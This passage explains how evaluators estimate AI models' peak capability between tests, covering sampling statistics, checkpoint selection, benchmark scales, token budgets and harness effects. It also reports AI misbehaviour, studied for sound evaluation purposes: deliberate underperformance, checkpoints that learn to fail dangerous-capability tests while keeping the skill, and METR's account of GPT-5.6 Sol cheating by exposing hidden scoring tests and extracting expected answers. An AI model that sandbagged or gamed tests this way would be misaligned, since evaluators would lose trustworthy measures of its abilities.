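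More attempts reduce the error in each score, but attempts at long tasks are expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that keeps sampling where the results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough or no longer changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The saving would be smaller for an evaluation that planned few runs. Stopping early is riskiest when a model succeeds very rarely, since testers may need to know about even one success. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

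### Choosing a checkpoint because it passed

Selection can also push a score down. Suppose a company may release a model only if it scores below 75 on a test of dangerous capability. The company has four checkpoints, each with a true level of 76, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. Each checkpoint has about a 37% chance of scoring below 75 by luck. If the company tests them in turn until one passes, it has about an 84% chance of finding one it can release. The passing score will average about 73, which is 3 points below the released model's true level.

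The company doesn't have to intend to cheat. It might adjust its training after every failed test and believe the adjustments worked. If they did, a new test should also give a lower score. But if the company used the same tasks to guide the adjustments, the model may have learned to refuse or fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill. A better check uses tasks that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Readers also need to know how many checkpoints the company tested, because a reported pass looks the same whether it came on the first try or the fourth.

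### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens each. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. The success rate appears to have doubled without the release of a new model.

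Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, two equally good checkpoints would split their 9 successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time by chance (p ≈ 0.37). The counts don't establish that the checkpoints were equally good either, because the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates run from about 7% to 65% for the earlier one and from 26% to 88% for the later one.

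With ten attempts each, the later checkpoint would have needed 9 successes for the difference to be statistically significant (p < 0.05). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, testing each checkpoint could take four or five billion tokens.

This uncertainty affects any estimate of the peak. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester who saw only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the peak by 30 points. If both true rates were 45%, the higher of the two scores would be about 9 points too high on average, and in this case it would have been 15 points too high.

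Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier one never had. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test combining the two simulations gives p ≈ 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" April version, based on a wider set of cybersecurity results, though these may not be exactly the two checkpoints that AISI tested.

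## How can a peak between two tests be estimated?

Suppose a model in training scores 50 on a test and 54 on the same test a month later. Any estimate of its peak in between depends on an assumption about how capability changes between the tests. Testers can express that assumption as a formula, run tests that need fewer resources during the month, or test saved checkpoints later.

### Straight lines and smoothed curves

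The simplest way to fill the gap is to draw a straight line between the two scores. At a fraction u of the way through the month, the line's height is

(1 − u) × 50 + u × 54.

This is a weighted average of the two scores, so it never rises above the higher one. The estimated peak is 54 whatever happened during the month. Likewise, if a chart joins any number of scores with straight lines, its highest point is always the observed maximum. Using that point as the estimated peak amounts to assuming there is no timing gap.

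Smoothing can give an even lower estimate. A moving average replaces each score with the average of that score and its neighbours. If a monthly test falls exactly on the peak of the earlier parabola (peak 80, a = 0.02), the tests before and after it score 62. The average of the three is 68, which is 12 points below the measured peak. With tests every ten days, the average would be 78.7, only 1.3 points below it, so smoothing does little harm when the averaging window is much shorter than the peak lasts.

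A curve that passes through every score, such as a parabola through three scores, can peak above the highest score. The height of that peak depends on the type of curve the analyst chose, and the method gives a single estimate without a range.

### A random walk tied to both scores

The simplest model that allows a hidden peak treats capability as a random walk, which moves up or down in many small, independent steps. A random walk with known values at both ends is called a Brownian bridge. If the two scores are a and b, the probability that capability rose above a level m between the tests is

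P(maximum above m) = exp(−2(m − a)(m − b) ÷ V)

for any m higher than both scores. V is the variance that the walk would build up over the interval if only its starting point were known. With V = 100, capability typically changes by about 10 points in a month.

*Study on optimal timing of mark-to-market for contingent credit risk control*, a finance paper, proves the formula with a symmetry argument. Some paths start at 50, touch 60 and end at 54. After first touching 60, the walk is as likely to go up as down, so each of these paths has an equally likely mirror image that ends at 66. The chance that a path from 50 to 54 touched 60 is therefore the likelihood of ending at 66 divided by the likelihood of ending at 54. On a bell curve centred on 50 with a variance of 100, that ratio is 0.30.

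With scores of 50 and 54, there is about a 30% chance that capability exceeded 60 during the month. The median peak is about 58, and the 95% upper limit is about 64. A steady upward trend would not change these figures, because the two scores already fix the model's overall gain.

To estimate the chance that capability exceeded a level at least once over several intervals, an analyst can multiply the chances that it stayed below the level in each interval and subtract the product from 1. Suppose four monthly scores are 50, 54, 43 and 55, again with V = 100. The chances of exceeding 60 in the three intervals are about 30%, 13% and 18%, so the chance of exceeding it at least once is about 50%, although no score was higher than 55. *On Markov chain approximations for computing boundary crossing probabilities of diffusion processes* (2021) describes the same correction for computer simulations,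 which otherwise miss any crossing between time steps.

If capability moves like Brownian motion, testing more often only slowly narrows the gap between the true peak and the highest reading. According to *Controlling the time discretization bias for the supremum of Brownian Motion* (2017), that gap is of order 1/√n for n evenly spaced readings. Halving it takes about four times as many tests, far more than if capability followed a smooth parabola.

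### How far to trust the bridge

The answer depends heavily on V, which testers rarely know.

| V | Typical monthly change | Median peak | Chance of exceeding 60 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 points | 55.6 | 0.8% | 58.4 |
| 100 | 10 points | 58.2 | 30% | 64.4 |
| 400 | 20 points | 63.9 | 74% | 76.6 |

Testers can estimate V from the average squared change between successive scores, after subtracting any trend. But six tests give only five changes, so a 95% confidence interval for V would run from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. If the estimate of V is 100, the upper limit on the peak could be from about 60 to 82.

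The formula also treats the scores as exact. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, noise adds 18 to the average squared change, and the analyst will overestimate V unless they subtract this amount. Uncertainty about the true levels at the two tests also widens the range of possible peaks. With the true V still at 100, this uncertainty raises the chance that the peak exceeds 60 from 30% to about 36%.

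A random walk made of small steps can't represent a sudden jump. If a company replaces a model with a much stronger one for a week and then switches back, a V estimated from ordinary weeks would make that week's peak look almost impossible. The walk can also go above 100%. An analyst working with very high or very low scores would first convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate, which has no upper or lower limit.

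The bridge formula is wrong for some systems. A released model's capability rarely falls, so its peak between two tests is usually its level at the later one, and the formula would overestimate it. The bridge makes more sense for a training run, or for a product whose developer keeps changing the weights.

### Averages hide peaks, and later scores help

Gaussian processes and state-space models relax some of these assumptions. In a Gaussian process, the analyst specifies how closely capability on one day should resemble capability a day, a week or a month later. The method produces an average curve and a band of uncertainty around it. The Brownian bridge is a special case in which the curve is very jagged and the scores are exact. A state-space model assumes that the system's true level changes a little from day to day and that each score equals that level plus noise. Both methods can handle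 noisy scores and uneven gaps between tests.

With either method, an analyst who reads the peak off the average curve can underestimate it. In the bridge example, the average of all possible paths is the straight line from 50 to 54, which has a maximum of 54, but the paths' own maxima average 58.7. The paths peak on different days, so averaging them day by day cancels out most of the peaks. An analyst can estimate the peak properly by generating thousands of possible curves that fit the scores, recording the maximum of each, and reporting the spread of those maxima.

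Later scores also improve estimates of earlier capability. A tester who has only the first score of 50 would estimate a level of 50 for the middle of the month, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. After the second score, the estimate becomes 52 and the standard deviation falls to 5. Later scores can also improve the estimate for a test day. Suppose capability typically changes by 3 points between tests and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The uncertainty about the level on a test day is 3 points using that day's score alone, 2.4 with all the earlier scores added, and 2.0 with the later ones added too.

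A developer deciding today whether to continue training doesn't have those later scores, so its estimate for today should have a wider range than one made for the same day six months later.

### Cheap tests between expensive ones

Some measurements need so little compute that developers can make them continuously. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is available at every training step. A short automated test needs more compute, but still far less than a long agent evaluation.

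An analyst can use a cheap test to estimate scores in the gap between two expensive tests. The first step is to learn, from occasions when both tests were run, how much the expensive score changes when the cheap one does. Suppose a 1-point rise on the cheap test has usually come with a 1.5-point rise on the expensive one. On day 12 of a 30-day gap, the cheap score is 4 points above the straight line joining its scores at the start and end of the gap. The corresponding line for the expensive test is at 51.6 that day, so the estimated expensive score is 51.6 + 1.5 × 4 = 57.6.

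A cheap test narrows the range of likely peaks even when it shows no bulge. If its movements have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the expensive test, they account for 64% of the variance, which reduces V from 100 to 36. If the cheap score follows a straight line all month, the 95% upper limit on the peak then falls from about 64 to about 60.

Some evidence suggests that loss can predict test scores. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the loss of a model with 13 billion weights on each benchmark, then converted that loss to a predicted accuracy. On four benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, the predictions were off by about 2% to 3% of the true score. Errors tended to be larger on noisier benchmarks. The researchers predicted from small models to a large one, so their results don't establish that loss can reveal a temporary peak within a single run.

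Testers can also make short tests more informative by choosing each question based on the previous answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. For several of these benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. The benchmarks measure behaviour such as truthfulness and refusing harmful requests, so a similar reduction for tests of hacking skill is plausible but unproven.

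A measure that takes little compute and was chosen because it grows steadily may detect peaks poorly. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi language model, assessed ten benchmarks partly by how closely their scores rose with the number of training steps. The rank correlation was above 0.5 for most of them. This is a sensible way to find benchmarks that track learning, but a benchmark would do badly on it if the skill being tested really did peak halfway through training, and a developer might discard that benchmark as noisy.

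Loss also doesn't reflect improvements to the harness, because it depends only on the model's weights and the text. A better harness could double the model's success rate on real tasks without changing its loss.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

These methods assume that every score is on the same scale. Over a year or two that is often false, because testers replace benchmarks that have become too easy for the models. If a model is tested on one benchmark in January and a harder one in June, the two percentages are not comparable.

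Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, offers a solution. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simple version to AI:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The researchers estimated all three from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores on more than one to link the benchmarks together.

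The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model at 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. An analyst with a January score on one and a June score on the other can convert both to index points and interpolate.

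The conversion is most precise near the middle of a benchmark's range. In a simplified version of the index used in the post *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, implies a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The post warns against taking the exact curves seriously, partly because real scores vary less near the ends of the range than the simplified version assumes. Still, a model with an almost perfect score could be slightly better than the benchmark requires or much better. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

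New benchmarks cause the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them. That would exaggerate the capability of a model that scores well on these benchmarks, which are the ones where the strongest models still have room to improve. Adding questions would not solve this, because the precision of the difficulty estimates depends mainly on how many models have taken the test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tens or hundreds of models give much less precise results than the large samples of people in educational testing. It proposes using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which carries more information than a right or wrong answer, but some companies don't reveal those probabilities.

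A single index can also hide a peak in one skill. If a model gets better at hacking but worse at mathematics, the index may stay flat. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Comparing models with people is an extreme case. The post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* points out that most people find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions very hard, while many models show the reverse, so no single number can rank them correctly on both. An estimate of a dangerous skill's peak should use benchmarks for that skill, even if that leaves fewer scores.

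The choice of benchmarks affects estimated growth rates too. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether its models had begun to improve faster. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the change. Anthropic considered benchmark selection its greatest source of uncertainty. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a break in the trend.

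When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months at moderate noise. But it also reported a change of pace in 38% of simulations that had none. An analyst who uses the latest growth rate to estimate capability since the last test could easily be extrapolating from noise.

### Estimating capability from the transcripts of solved tasks

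When several models solve every task on a benchmark, their scores are the same, but the transcripts of how they solved the tasks may differ. An October 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, tested whether these transcripts can show how capable a model is on harder tasks.

The researchers simulated saturation with past results. For each half-year, they took models from the previous half-year as references and picked out the tasks that the three strongest references had all solved. Using only successful transcripts from those easy tasks, they predicted newer models' capability on the remaining, harder tasks. In the best method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which came from the more capable system.

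Across 16 new models, this method had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In unsquared units, the baseline's error was about 2.3 times as large. The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed no progress, giving every new model the average capability of the older ones. A simple trend line would have been a harder test. The improvement was statistically significant for coding and cybersecurity but not for science or mathematics taken separately.

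The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. The first models in the study to write out long reasoning before answering came in early 2025. The judge underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind. Hiding the reasoning text only roughly halved the error. A developer relying on transcripts would have underestimated capability when it was rising unusually fast.

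Accuracy also depends on access to the model's reasoning. Without it, the error roughly tripled in coding and science and nearly quadrupled in cybersecurity. Many companies hide their models' reasoning from outsiders, but on coding the method still beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tried.

Transcripts could help estimate past peaks because they take up little space and can outlast the model that produced them. If a company kept the transcripts from a routine test during training, analysts could compare them with transcripts from neighbouring dates. However, the preprint compared different models, and two checkpoints of the same model taken a week apart may be much harder to distinguish.

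### Going back to saved checkpoints

If the checkpoints saved between two tests still exist, testers can test them directly instead of inferring what happened. For small models, this takes little enough compute to do in bulk. Heineman and colleagues evaluated 3,200 intermediate checkpoints of models with one billion weights. Long agent tests take much more compute. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, can use a billion tokens, so testing 20 checkpoints could take 20 billion.

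Under ideal conditions, six of the 20 are enough. If scores rise steadily to a single peak and then fall steadily, and contain no noise, testers can use Fibonacci search. It is named after the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose the best checkpoint is number 15:

1. Testers start with checkpoints 8 and 13. Number 13 scores higher, so the peak must come after number 8.
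2. They test number 16. It beats number 13, so the peak comes after number 13.
3. They test number 18. It scores lower than number 16, which leaves numbers 14 to 17.
4. They test number 15. It beats number 16, which leaves numbers 14 and 15.
5. They test number 14. It scores lower, so number 15 is the best.

The spacing lets testers reuse one earlier score at every step after the first. Each extra test also lets them search considerably more checkpoints, and with seven tests they could find the best of 33.

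Noise can make the search permanently discard the part of the run that contains the peak. If two checkpoints truly differ by 4 points and each score has a standard error of 3, the worse one will score higher about 17% of the time. Four times as many attempts per checkpoint would reduce that to about 3%, but testing six checkpoints would then take as many attempts as testing 24 did before, which is more than testing all 20 once.

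*Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits* (Poiani, Jourdan and colleagues, 2024) studies the search for the best of several options, such as checkpoints, when every measurement is noisy and the true values have a single peak. It proves that in the worst case, the number of measurements has to grow in proportion to the number of options. This happens on a flat curve with one spike, where testing a checkpoint away from the spike gives no hint about where the spike is. Fibonacci search would fail there even without noise, because two equal scores don't show which side the spike is on. On easier curves, when testers want to be very sure of the answer, nearly all the measurements should go to the best option and its immediate neighbours.

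The search may also settle on a lower peak when the curve has several, with no sign that a higher one exists. If testers suspect this, they can run a quick test on all 20 checkpoints and save the full test for the most promising few, plus some chosen at random in case the quick test misses the peak. As before, the final score should come from a fresh run.

Deleted checkpoints cannot be tested later. If a developer kept only every fourth checkpoint, the peak may have occurred at one of the deleted ones, and testers must estimate it from the scores of the nearest saved checkpoints. Developers can limit this problem by keeping all checkpoints until an expensive test is complete, and by saving extra ones whenever the score on a cheaper test rises unexpectedly.

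A saved checkpoint preserves only the weights. If testers run it with a harness built six months later, the result may exceed anything the model could have done at the time. To find the peak for the original period, they also need the tools and prompts that were available then.

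## How much does the test setup change the measured capability?

The invented model scored 11 points below its true peak of 80 because it was tested with a plain harness and a hastily written prompt. On real tests, the loss varies widely. In one 2026 test, a different harness raised a model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. In another, giving a model hundreds of times more tokens raised its score by less than half a point.

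### Larger token budgets

AISI has studied the effect of the token budget in the most detail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations), and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many subjects).

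All six models used the same simple harness and made ten attempts at each task. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaced the older part with a summary (compaction). A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts the harness reported whether each answer was correct. The researchers also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted 71 hacking exercises, and five had attempted The Last Ones, the simulated network attack.

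The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the usual published limit to the study's own.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
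| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 1 million would therefore have missed a lot, while one who stopped at the upper end of the usual range would have missed very little. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the study used only twelve of its problems, so each problem is worth about 8 points.

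On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and a medical conversation offers little chance of that. McFadyen and colleagues also say the harness or the automated grader may have held the scores down, so the plateau doesn't prove that the models had reached their limit. By contrast, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the cap. The researchers set a low bar for this, counting a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

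Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the frontier's 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking exercises from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task takes people 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

The token budget also changed how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months, and a developer's twofold safety margin would be used up in the same time.

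A single attempt is still affordable with a larger token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each repeated several times. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22, and adding another 22 would require a billion tokens.

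### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time people take on 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly (a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1), with a lot of variation around this trend.

Suppose an hour-long task needs 500,000 tokens, and longer tasks need proportionally more. A cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt then prevents a model from finishing any task longer than five hours. The cap doesn't affect the score of an older model that can only do tasks of up to two hours, because it would fail the longer ones anyway. But a newer model that could do 20-hour tasks appears to be limited to five-hour ones. The measured improvement is 2.5-fold when the real improvement is tenfold, and the elicitation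 gap has grown from zero to 15 hours.

Several results fit this explanation. No model that AISI tested completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive models task by task on six benchmarks. The newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six, and on four of them the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. They were more consistent on five benchmarks but used clearly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A test with a small budget will miss much of the newer models' progress.

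But newer models can also make a cap less restrictive by using tokens more efficiently. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking exercises on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each, which closed the gap for those tasks. The overall gap will grow if the length of the tasks models can do increases faster than their token efficiency, and testers can find out only by rerunning some tasks with a much larger budget.

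### More attempts, and a way to recognise success

Tests that allow only one answer can underestimate a model's ability. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, letting a model submit more answers within an attempt raised the success rate on every benchmark, by between 6 percentage points (FrontierMath) and 17 (HLE). On HLE, the gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 when they weren't.

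Such feedback is realistic in a test of attack software, which visibly works or fails, but not in a test of medical advice. On HealthBench, models without feedback often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The study gave credit for the best submission, which is reasonable for measuring peak capability, but a user could not expect to get results that good.

Testers can also divide the same number of tokens among several independent attempts. On HLE, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% with one long attempt to 61% with ten short ones. On HealthBench, where an answer counted as a success if it beat the study's median score, the chance rose from 50% to 78%. More tokens had barely helped on HealthBench, so a tester who varied only the token budget would have missed this gain.

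On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from replacing one long attempt with several short ones. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. The part of the elicitation gap that depends on how attempts are split seems to be shrinking, but the part caused by small token budgets can grow.

Companies sometimes report results from many attempts. According to *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity work, OpenAI ran some hacking tasks 16 times for its GPT-5 series and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 tries. Under the usual formula for this measure, a task that the model solved once in 16 runs scores 75%, and one that it solved five times scores 100%. *CT0* accepts such scores as upper bounds for judging risk, but objects that companies leave out the token budgets and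 harness details needed to reproduce them, and that readers may compare them with single-attempt scores.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026.

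The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, this harness kept the private reasoning between moves and used compaction when the history became long. "Reasoning effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

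| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

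The adapter runs cost less at every setting, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher under the adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already investigated the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

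OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products also keep that reasoning. The official harness therefore tested the models under conditions they had not been trained for. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, so its July account is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own results for Astra, which show an even larger gap.

Under the definition of peak capability used here, 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's peak on these games that day. The adapter was available, and it cost less than the run that scored 62.7%. The 99.9% is the highest of six scores, but luck can't have added much because the lowest was 96.7%. A score so close to 100% can't show how Astra would do on harder games.

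The 62.7% is still the right figure for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize tested under the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the gap between 99.9% and 7.8% came from the harness rather than the new model.

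### Prompts, refusals and training

Small changes to a prompt can alter the score, as Faghih and colleagues found when they reworded questions. For agents, prompts can also affect the model's strategy. McFadyen and colleagues' harness, for example, prompted a model to refine its last answer or try something substantially different. A harness that accepted the first answer would have ended many attempts before the model reached a solution.

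Refusals can lower a score substantially. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks but refuses 30% of them, and the refused tasks are as hard as the others on average, it will score 42%. Testers can count refusals separately, but they can't assume the refused tasks are as hard as the rest, because the most dangerous tasks are the most likely to be refused. Testing a helpful-only version of the model measures its capability more directly. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final checkpoint and what it called a "railfree" version.

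Models may also do badly because they have had no practice with a particular tool or type of task. Brief fine-tuning can sometimes fix this, and a determined user with access to the weights could do it after release. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed fine-tuning and other "post-training enhancements", such as better prompts and tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated that most of these enhancements improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Those estimates describe much weaker models, so they are not a guide to the gains available today.

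Finally, a model might deliberately underperform, and in a table of scores these failures would look the same as failures caused by a lack of ability.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Changing the scoring rule can affect measured capability more than changing the harness. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

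METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

None of them is a good estimate of the model's peak ability to solve software tasks honestly. The 11.3 hours could be too low, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. It could also be too high if METR missed some cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. It would also make Sol look better than it is if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve.

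The 270-hour figure reflects a different skill, passing tasks by any available means. That skill could matter a great deal to someone worried about agents breaking out of restricted environments. But these tasks were not designed to measure it, and the result is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Choosing this figure because it is the highest would also change the scoring rule, which has to stay fixed.

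To get a better estimate, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. Different instructions might also help, because METR believes the wording of the prompts affects how often a model cheats. In the meantime, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark results OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work.

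### Standard setups and maximal ones

Standard setups let evaluators compare models with each other and over time. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap and simple harness for this reason, although it acknowledges that they understate what models can do. If AISI had raised the budget with each new model, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Results at a low budget also indicate what people with few resources could achieve, as McFadyen and colleagues point out. ARC Prize says a truly general system should solve its games through a minimal interface, without help designed by the system's developer.

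These are good reasons to publish standard scores, but not to compare them with a danger threshold. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A capable attacker could easily afford the larger budget. A common setup also isn't equally fair to every model. The Standard harness left out something that OpenAI's models had been trained to use, and a model trained without it would have lost less performance.

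Maximal setups are expensive and hard to reproduce, and there is always another harness to try. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and described their results as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve. AISI found that the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview it tested was still improving on the simulated network attacks even at 100 million tokens per attempt.

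A capability curve avoids much of the conflict. If testers run every model across the same wide range of budgets, readers can compare models at any budget and also see each model's highest score. AISI and Irregular suggest deciding where to stop by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets, falls as the model begins to succeed, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone trying to limit costs. For dangerous capabilities, testers should go beyond that budget, because an attacker may be willing to pay more for one success.

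Testers can't place harnesses on a single scale in the same way, so they have to report each harness's results separately. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses.

### Outdated models in academic papers

Much published research does not test the strongest models or fully describe its setup. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper and checked a sample by hand. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available to the public when the tests took place.

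The median paper was 10.45 index points behind the frontier, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place, so for the rest the researchers assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than average, but their figure doesn't depend on an assumed test date.

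The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Hundreds of papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to have tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, a model from 2022 and 2023. But most of them wrote only "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5, so some may have used a better model.

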